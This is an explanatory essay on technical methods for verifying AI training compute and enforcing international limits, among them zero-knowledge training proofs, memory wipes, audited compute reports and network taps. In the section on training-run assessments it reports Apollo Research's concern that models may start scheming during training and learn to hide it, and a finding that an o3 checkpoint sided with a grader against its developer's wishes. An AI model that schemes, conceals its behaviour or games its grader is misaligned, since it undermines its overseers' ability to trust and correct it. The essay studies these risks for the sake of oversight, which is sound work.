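A power sensor can show that a chip is probably training a model, but not what data the training uses or how much computing has already gone into the model. Regulation depends on such details. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations in a stricter category. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that regulators have to rely on developers to report the total.

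### Why training is harder to check

An auditor can check one of a model's answers without looking at any other, but each step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s, and repeating the whole run to check it would take the same number of operations.

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text (pre-training), then fine-tune it on selected examples, and often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model produces its own training material in this last stage, so much of the computing is inference. Developers can also train one model on another's output, and anyone writing a rule that limits computing has to decide whether the first model's computing counts toward the limit.

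To repeat even part of a training run, a verifier needs the training data, the order in which it was used, and the code, as well as the weights. These are some of a developer's most valuable secrets.

The claim that no undeclared run took place is still the hardest to support, because the developer has to account for all its chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that issue certificates for the work they do, and notes that an operator might delete or hide some of the certificates.

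### Proof-of-learning

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between saves. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights, and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. Because training involves many random choices whose effects accumulate in the weights, someone who stole the finished model would find it hard to invent a believable training history for it.

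*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests using the method to settle disputes over who owns a model, or to detect corrupted training when many machines share the work. But it also cites a 2023 study that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in it, which researchers cannot fully fix until they understand the mathematics of training better. Researchers also had not worked out how to keep the checks practical for the largest training runs.

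A more basic problem for governance is that proof-of-learning shows that a developer did at least a certain amount of training, while enforcing a limit requires evidence that the developer did no more than the limit allows. A developer could secretly train a model for months, start a declared run from the resulting weights, and produce an accurate record of the declared run only.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a similar risk, that a developer could split one large run into many small ones. It suggests that every run start from random weights generated from a set seed. The verifier can generate the same weights, and if a run started from a partly trained model, its starting weights would not match them. The order of the training data might also have to come from a certified random process.

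Hardware could also count the total by keeping a running tally. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor beside each AI chip that attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, stating how much computing went into it. The next chip adds its own work and passes the receipt on. The processors have to track where each result came from, because if two results drew on the same earlier result, its computing would otherwise be counted twice. The scheme depends on secure casing and new hardware that would take years to reach most data centres.

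### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The two research groups that discussed proving training compute at AViD were from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris. Pascal Berrang of Birmingham leads projects on proving safety properties in zero knowledge and on proving that two models are the same, but his list of projects includes no design or cost for proving training compute. The Paris group published a detailed design, by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, on 3 June, less than three weeks after the workshop.

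Some proofs about training do not cover how much computing was used. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a saved version of a model has a property its developer claims for it. The size of the proof does not depend on the number of training steps, which keeps its computing needs low but also means that it contains no evidence of how many steps there were.

Proving each step takes far more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning with a small add-on the natural starting point, because most of the model's weights stay fixed. VeriLoRA, which proves this kind of fine-tuning, needed about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, one GPU would take nearly eight years to prove a million steps. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

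Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the developer's extra cost during training to between 2% and 10%. Their design has four steps.

1. **Commit.** Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights, together with a public limit on the total computing.
2. **Prove the first step.** The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
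3. **Record.** During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. Network taps hash the traffic between servers, because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for work that never took place.
4. **Answer challenges.** The auditor names a step and some randomly chosen values. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs and proves that those values follow from the committed data.

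Most of the saving comes from the last step. The GPUs do the heavy calculation outside the proof, and the proof covers only the sampled values. With 4,605 samples, an error that affects at least 1% of the values has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of going undetected. Unlike FlashProve, the design checks the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, so the developer would not have to convert the model to integers.

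Each proof also carries a running total. If *F*(*t*) is the computing used up to step *t*, *s* is the computing in one step and *L* is the limit, the proof requires

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *s* and *F*(*t*) ≤ *L*

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 405 billion weights, a step with 16 million tokens would take about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the developer could prove about 257,000 steps, and the next proof would fail.

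| Extra cost for a $100 million training run | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Making the computation exactly repeatable | $1.6 million to $8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5 million to $1.5 million |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Negligible |

The first figure comes from a test with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. One common way of dividing a large model among chips would add more overhead until someone writes new software for it. The table also omits the cost of producing the proofs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put at a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

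These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The backward pass is the riskiest part. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in a GPU's own arithmetic for a complete language model, even one with only a million weights. A fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter for current frontier models.

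Faulty hardware is another problem, because a cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of Llama's size. They think a first deployable version would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols for proving properties of AI* describes a related project on counting operations, which could end in a proof that some of the goals are impossible.

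### Challenging the memory

Even a perfect proof of one run would not show whether a second run was taking place on other chips. At AViD, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a way to look for undeclared work without replacing a data centre's hardware. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, he would use memory challenges, or cryptographic proofs that memory has been erased, as a foundation for showing what a data centre is doing.

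Memory is useful to check because training needs much more of it than inference does. A common training set-up uses about 16 bytes per weight, including the numbers that track how the weight should change, while inference can use as few as two. A model with 400 billion weights would need about 6.4 terabytes for training and 0.8 for inference, not counting the memory used to process text.

A memory challenge works as follows.

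1. The operator declares its work and how much memory the work needs.
2. The verifier fills the spare memory with random data. Random data cannot be compressed, so the operator has to keep all of it.
3. At unpredictable times, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks.
4. The operator has to return each block before a deadline that is too short to fetch it from somewhere else.
5. If the answers are correct and on time, the verifier infers that the memory held the random data and was not available for other work.

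Suppose the operator deletes 10% of the blocks to make room for secret training. Each challenge then has a 90% chance of being for a block that the operator still has. The chance of passing 44 challenges is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, so the verifier detects the cheating 99% of the time. If only 1% of the blocks are missing, the verifier needs 459 challenges for the same confidence. But 1% of a terabyte is 10 gigabytes, which at 16 bytes per weight is enough to train only a very small model.

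The operator could also keep the random data and delete the declared model. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the rest of the memory is being used for the declared work, which it could get, for example, by rerunning the computation behind some of the answers.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a version in which the GPU stores a block of data. At random intervals, the GPU has to combine the block with a new random number in a memory-intensive calculation. If the operator has moved the block out of the GPU's fast memory, the answer should arrive late. Random challenges use less computing and power than continuous ones.

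#### How long does a full wipe take?

A verifier can go further and have the operator overwrite all the memory at once, which would also erase a partly trained model. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports experiments with such wipes at Amodo. Sending enough random data to fill a rack's 500 terabytes would take two to three hours over an ordinary data-centre link. Amodo therefore has the machine generate the data from a short seed, as Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*.

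The danger is that a cheat could delete the data and generate it again when asked. To prevent this, the value stored at each location *n* depends on the values at several earlier locations *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ))

Recreating one deleted value means recreating the values it depends on. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which its test processor could compute 40,900 hashes. It arranged the values so that recreating any of them would take at least 65,536 hashes, or about 1.6 milliseconds.

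This protection is slow to set up because the machine has to compute many values that it never stores. Filling 130 gigabytes would at first have taken about 61 hours. By dividing the memory into small sections, Amodo cut the estimated time for all the working memory in one unit of a current Nvidia GB200 rack to 43 minutes. Including the disks would raise the estimate to more than 24 hours. The firm's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

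The inference from correct answers to honest use of the memory depends on several assumptions:

- **The verifier knows about all the memory.** Disks and network switches store data too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the switches.
- **The operator fills all the connected memory at the same time.** Otherwise it could move a secret model from one device to another ahead of the wipe.
- **No other machine can supply the answers in time.** Bursuc and colleagues note that a prover who can pass the task to another device trivially defeats this kind of protocol. Someone would have to check for hidden machines nearby.
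- **The operator has no faster processor than the verifier expects.** With one, it could recreate deleted values before the deadline.
- **The memory that nobody can wipe is too small to matter.** The operating system and drivers have to stay somewhere. Amodo expects to keep this below one gigabyte.

These conditions are easier to meet in a sealed rack than in a whole data centre. Cankaya treats "memory pinging" as an optional addition to network taps.

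### Accounts of how companies use their computing

Two proposals from November 2026 would use bookkeeping and audits to address undeclared computing at companies that already let auditors in. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) recommends that AI companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants companies to start slowing down as soon as possible.

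He divides the auditors' job into confirming that the computing they can see matches the report and confirming that the company has no other computing. Almost any restriction short of switching off the chips needs both checks. For example, a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model fails if the company can run the model on chips that nobody is watching.

A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out the details. A company would log every job with its chip type, the time it took and the person or account responsible. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to separate "capabilities" work, which makes AI more powerful, from everything else. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with an estimated error rate, and an auditor would verify them.

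In one of two examples, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its computing for capabilities. In the other, a slowdown reduces that share to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a company mislabelled a project that used 10% of the computing in that group, it would appear in about 96% of such samples, although a reader would still have to recognise that it was mislabelled.

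Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they cannot define capabilities work precisely and expect many edge cases. They also acknowledge that executives could lie, or employees could conspire without the leadership knowing. A company could move research to computers outside the report, or gradually classify more of it as something else, without anyone intending to deceive. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, so the logs would lack those transcripts.

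They conclude that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to exploit the gaps. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is a projection for a system that no company has tried, so it deserves much less confidence than a measured error rate. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, a company with a 20% limit could be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed.

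The proposal's main strength is that a company could start without new hardware. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Later, companies would make them in financial reports or under a specific law, with serious penalties for false statements. Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who had to sign such a report would want the company to check it carefully.

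The search for hidden computing must also extend beyond large data centres, because spreading training over many small sites weakens compute thresholds. MIRI lists chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware as countermeasures.

### Outsiders inside a training run

The amount of computing a training run used does not show whether it produced a dangerous model. In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed "training-run assessments" with three tiers of access, a proposal that MINT Lab summarises. Apollo worries that, before anyone tests the final version, a model may begin to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, or the developer may train away the visible signs.

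- **Checkpoint evaluations.** Assessors test versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests itself, or let the assessors choose new tests as they go. They would need large amounts of the model's raw reasoning, which could reveal trade secrets, so Apollo would keep it on the developer's machines and limit what leaves them.
- **Data evaluations.** Assessors also see the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement-learning tasks, the scoring systems and records of what the model did during training. Tests on saved versions show only how the model behaves on the assessors' tasks. These records show what training actually rewarded.
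- **Process reviews.** Assessors examine the developer's decisions, such as adding data in the middle of a run or changing the tasks after a warning sign. Each correction may be reasonable, but a developer that repeatedly trains a model to produce nicer-looking reasoning may end up teaching it to conceal the bad kind.

Apollo has some evidence that saved versions can differ a great deal. It studied a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, after some further fine-tuning of its own. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, and an earlier one 40%. One scenario is little evidence of how common such changes are, but testing either version alone would have missed this one.

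Developers already do some of this work. Anthropic reviewed the training tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, but admitted that the review "did not catch every problematic environment in time to avoid training on it". Apollo argues that outsiders could bring experience from several companies and would not delay a release, because they would work while training was under way. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two saved versions that behave differently.

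The assessors would depend on the developer for the real versions and complete records. Commitments made during training could show that nobody had later replaced a saved version, but only process reviews would show why the developer made its choices.

### Should verified inference come first?

Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would start with an easier goal than verifying training. Data centres could keep running approved models, and verifiers would check that the centres were not training new ones. Verifiers would not have to judge whether a particular training run was acceptable, because no training would be allowed in those data centres.

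It is practical to start this way because methods for checking inference are further along, and companies want them for their own security. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres, because the verification tools are not ready. Verified inference appeals to people who want a treaty because it would let governments stop training without losing the services that AI already provides.

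*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that fairly crude measures could be enough at first. One is to wipe memory every few minutes, so that a new model disappears before the operator can copy it elsewhere. Another is to check outputs by rerunning them, closely enough that hidden messages could use less than 0.01% of the available capacity. The post's author thinks either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that finding a way around them would take at least a year, which governments could use to develop better measures.

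Amodo's wipe, at 43 minutes without disks, is still far too slow to run every few minutes. The guess of a year also excludes rapid research by AI systems, a large exception now that AI is helping the leading developers with their own research.

Reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem. A company could have an approved model attempt millions of programming problems in a monitored data centre, then use the best answers to train a new model on hidden chips. Every answer would come from genuine inference, so it would pass a check on the model and its output. Dean and Larsen's logs would record whether inference feeds into training, but a proof of inference does not cover how an answer is later used.

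Lifland objects to relying on limits that only delay training runs, even if verifiers can enforce them. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and the unused improvements would build up into what he calls a software overhang. When training resumed, progress could come in a burst. Meanwhile, China could steal the improvements, or they could spread to other developers. He would therefore also limit the computing that companies use for AI research, which is why he considers the disclosures so important.

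His objection is strongest against a long pause. If the alternative is no agreement, verified inference could still be worth having for a year or two, provided that governments also look for hidden chips and do not treat the checks as proof that AI development has stopped.

Slowing the research itself would require a different kind of verification. MIRI's Aaron Scher examined more than 20 options, including international search warrants, intelligence gathering and automated reviews of training code that involve a human only when something looks wrong. Legal protection for whistleblowers is the easiest option to introduce and needs no new technology.

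## How would the methods be combined, and how close are they to use?

Every method for checking AI systems leaves something unchecked. A proof of inference doesn't show what a company's other chips are doing, and a power sensor can't show which model is running.

| Method | What it shows | What the verifier has to trust | Cost | Main failure | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Which program ran on the protected data | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | About 7% more running time in ordinary use | Someone with physical access forges a report | A 744-billion-weight model on eight H200s |
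| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | An answer came from the committed weights | The mathematics and its own checking software | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of each request proved | Work that the provider never offers for proof | A 400-billion-weight model, 1,024 tokens at a time |
| Recomputation with network taps | Recorded answers match the declared model | The taps and the cluster that reruns the work | About $885,000 for taps on 200,000 GPUs | Work that bypasses the taps | Answers from models of up to 32 billion weights, without taps |
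| Power sensors | Whether a chip is doing the declared kind of work | The sensor and the reference recording | Guards, and false alarms to investigate | A reference recording that already contains training | Kimpson's test on one H200 |
| Memory challenges and wipes | Spare memory holds random data, not a hidden model | A complete list of the memory, and the deadline for answers | An estimated 43 minutes per wipe, or over 24 hours with disks | Memory or machines missing from the list | Timed tests on H200 server hardware |
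| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A run followed the declared procedure and stayed under a limit | The mathematics and the network taps | An estimated 2% to 10% on top of training | A second run on undeclared chips | Overhead tests with a 7-billion-weight model |
| Formal verification | A design meets its specification | The proof checker and the specification | 0.6 person-years, plus AI agents, for a small operating system | A device that differs from its design | 123 open-source libraries |
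| Audited compute reports | How a company divides up its computing | The company's logs and the auditors | Auditors' and reviewers' time | Chips that the company leaves out | None |

Most of the hardware tests used a single server or less, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. Five of the eight methods fail mainly in much the same way, when the operator keeps some work or equipment out of the check. Using all five together would not reveal a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

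### When does a second check help?

Suppose two checks each catch 80% of attempts to cheat. If they fail independently, an attempt gets past both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the pair catches 96%. If the attempts that get past one check also get past the other, the pair catches only 80%, the same as one check alone.

Many real pairs fall in between. Suppose both checks rely on the same signing key, and the operator has a 15% chance of stealing it. Each check still misses 20% of attempts overall, but most of those misses come from the stolen key. The operator gets past both about 15.3% of the time, so the second check raises the detection rate from 80% to only about 85%.

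An attestation report and signed telemetry from the same chip are a pair of this kind. A power sensor and a memory challenge make a better pair, because a cheating operator has to disguise the chip's current and also find somewhere else to keep the random data. That advantage disappears if both send their results through the same box and the operator has compromised it.

Some combinations are a single check with several parts, all of which must work. Recomputation between rival states, for example, needs trustworthy taps and a trustworthy cluster for the reruns. If each independently has a 90% chance of working as intended, the whole check has an 81% chance.

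The verifier also has to decide how many alarms should trigger an investigation. Suppose two independent checks each catch 80% of cheating. Investigating when either one gives an alarm catches 96% of cheating but nearly doubles the false alarms. Investigating only when both do removes most false alarms but catches only 64% of cheating.

Cankaya extends his argument for sampling to layers, since a state hiding its cheating has to get past all of them every time. He borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that a state has no incentive to cheat when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. He also points out that a state can build a replica of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret. It would then use only attacks that had worked reliably, so a detection rate measured against unpractised attackers would be too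 high.

### Six layers

Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues published a layered design in July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and leaves smaller ones alone. It divides verification into four questions:

- Did the declared models and outputs come from the computations that the operator described?
- Do the declared models, data and code follow the agreed rules?
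- What else were the chips in known data centres doing?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

The design has six layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use equipment outside the chips (network taps and analog sensors). The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, and that using several would protect against the failure of one.

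This design uses sensors for a more ambitious purpose than Kimpson's experiment did. The verifier reruns samples of the declared work to calculate how much computing all of it should have needed, then compares that total with an estimate from the data centre's power meters. A higher estimate from the meters suggests undeclared work. Baker's later research with Kimpson and Graham found that power use is a weak indicator of the amount of computing, so this comparison could miss a lot of undeclared work.

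Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic for some of them. The tap and sensor layers both need trusted clusters to analyse their data, so one compromised cluster could defeat both. Interviews and whistleblower programmes both depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. As AI agents take over more of a developer's research, fewer people may need to know.

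The layers that rely on people are also the most readily available. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems they list include checking a scanned chip against its published design and detecting data that an operator has designed to fool a partial rerun of training.

They also warn that verification can do harm by exposing secrets or concentrating power. For example, some equipment that checks chips could also switch them off, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

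### The Oxford report

A larger group, based mainly at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion in the same month. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from four pessimistic assumptions, so that their conclusions will still hold if conditions turn out badly:

- Developers can train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers have to check small data centres too.
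- Algorithms improve quickly, so the same amount of computing produces much more capable models.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may need to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The report's first main finding is that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment. Checking AI development and use in data centres appears possible within a few years of serious effort. One scheme would combine special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres with a separate data centre, inspected by all parties, where they could run private computations.

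The second finding is that technical and political barriers will continue to limit some agreements, especially detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The third is that research and policy work now can make later agreements cheaper and less of a threat to national security.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
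| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" arise because a state that shares chips or knowledge has to accept that the other side might misuse them. Limits on training belong in the fifth row, where the answer changes from "no" to "yes" only if governments make the effort. Five years from publication would be mid-2030.

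The two designs support each other less than they seem to, because Miles Brundage is an author of both. According to both, the technical methods of 2025 were not good enough for a treaty between rivals, so a sceptic would probably disagree with them mainly about the remaining engineering.

### A data centre that may run only approved models

Under Plan A, a data centre may run approved models but not train new ones. Each part of the verification system has a clear job in enforcing this rule, and Cankaya's design would combine them roughly as follows.

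1. **Declaration.** The states agree on a list of approved models, perhaps those that have passed a standard set of tests. The operator commits to the weights and code of each model. It also declares the chips and memory in the building.
2. **Installation.** Technicians fit network taps, and both sides inspect the wiring. Each side distrusts any chip made outside its own country, even after inspection. Processors from different suppliers therefore calculate the same hashes, and the results have to agree.
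3. **Operation.** The taps send hashes of the traffic to the verifier. Guards and cameras record who enters and which machines they touch. Other sensors raise an alarm if the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds.
4. **Challenge.** An isolated cluster reruns a random sample of the work and releases only an answer in an agreed form, such as "match" or "no match".
5. **Inspection.** Inspectors examine a random sample of the taps, sensors and seals. If a rerun has failed to match, the two sides first look for a technical fault. The operator reveals more only if they can't find one.

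Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day, so software would have to do nearly all of the checking.

If the operator secretly trained a new model across many racks, the chips would have to exchange updates, and this traffic on a tapped cable would not match anything an approved model would produce. Taps at the edge of the site would miss these exchanges, so Plan A would also remove the fast network between racks. The slower network for prompts and answers would need a speed limit, or the operator could send the updates over it instead. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one update for a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours. The operator could reduce the limit's effect by compressing the updates or sending them less often.

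The operator could instead train within a single rack, where a tap on the rack's outside cables would record nothing. A regular memory wipe would delete the partly trained model, and a power sensor might detect the training before then. The taps could detect training spread across several racks, so the checks complement one another.

Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Every answer would match on a rerun, so software on the isolated cluster would have to classify the text by its purpose, and the two states would have to agree on that software. He argues that a system able to do this could also detect unapproved models and hidden training, at least on the equipment it monitors.

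None of these checks covers sites the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope, so verifiers would have to find them through intelligence agencies, chip records and whistleblowers. Hidden chips also limit how much the other checks can achieve. If 0.1% of a country's chips are hidden, slowing training at the monitored sites by much more than a thousandfold helps little, because the hidden chips could then do most of the training.

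Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports work on this kind of agreement but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into it. Checks on training are probably harder to build, but they would allow some training to continue, which a government might find easier to accept than a complete pause.

### Pilots and refits

Amodo is trying to make several of these parts work together. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the rerun method that allows for small differences. Researchers had tested DiFR on recorded answers, but a working pilot would also have to capture the right data from live traffic. Amodo has separate projects on hashing network traffic, designing taps, analysing power use and wiping memory.

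Lucid Computing's testbed uses racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. The outside team that attacks the equipment also controls the test plan, which should make its results more useful than those from a company testing its own product.

The effort is still small. Perrigo (2026) describes "a small group of engineers" in the TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. In October, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, interviewed Tom Milton on its podcast about verification technology and an AI slowdown.

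Amodo's work on memory wipes shows how early the engineering is. The firm first wiped a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with two gigabytes of working memory, and then ran timing tests on server hardware. samdorey reports that Amodo had to correct its original results because they left out part of the security requirement. The corrected time of 43 minutes is projected rather than measured, and even one such wipe a day would take 3% of a machine's time. Because disks are slow, Amodo plans to study data centres that keep them away from the computing units.

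Fitting equipment to existing data centres avoids waiting for new chips. Cankaya notes that taps can go at different levels of a network, inside the building or at its edge. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, however, the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. The checks from a quick refit may therefore be weaker.

Cankaya wants an agreement's equipment to take weeks or months to install, using parts that manufacturers can already supply in quantity. He expects governments and companies to accept a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, though below 1% would be ideal. He estimates that taps alone fit well within that budget, but it would also have to cover the isolated cluster, the sensors and years of guarding. The installation times are targets for a finished design, and the design still needs testing.

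Lifland and Dean and Larsen propose audited reports on computing use, which need no refit. But for rival states, these reports would only be a starting point for an inspection, because each government could order its companies to lie.

### Would better tools make agreement easier?

Arms-control history gives reasons for doubt. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks in early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than the science. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

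Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow some monitoring. His main worry is that solving one problem can make another worse. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find cheating, but it also helps them extract secrets from the same records. The host then wants to hand over less data, which leaves more uncertainty. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access.

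Cankaya's design answers part of this objection. If an isolated cluster releases only "match" or "no match", inspectors can learn little more through better analysis. The problem returns when a rerun fails to match, because the operator may then have to reveal more to prove its innocence. A state could raise doubts on purpose to learn the other's secrets, so the two sides would need to agree on the limits of an investigation before the first mismatch.

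Daley's other objection is harder to answer with technology, because verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. A country that expects a lasting advantage from building a more powerful AI first has much less reason to accept limits, or even to give its rival warning.

Verification can make an interest in a treaty easier to act on. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A similar trial of AI monitoring would need American and Chinese engineers, but *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* found almost nobody in mainland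 China working on treaty verification.

States may not have to wait for the tools. They could rely on inspectors and satellites during the kind of shutdown that David (in Somerville) describes. As the tools improved, data centres could restart under supervision.

This approach avoids much of Daley's dilemma. An inspector who confirms that a rack has no power learns almost nothing about the models it used to run. Checking for a restart is also much easier than distinguishing training from inference. The verifier would still have to look for hidden chips, but the known ones would need much simpler monitoring.

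The drawback is the loss of the services that those data centres provide. Governments could limit this loss by shutting down only some sites, but the others would then need the checks that are not ready. If the agreement did not cover those other sites, developers could move their training there. The 1963 treaty left a similar gap by not covering underground tests, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

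A complete shutdown is hard to imagine without a serious shock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as events that produced deep and fairly rapid cooperation. The joint slowdown scenario in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also begins after a "warning shot". If governments acted after such an event, the length of the shutdown would depend partly on how far the pilots had progressed by then.
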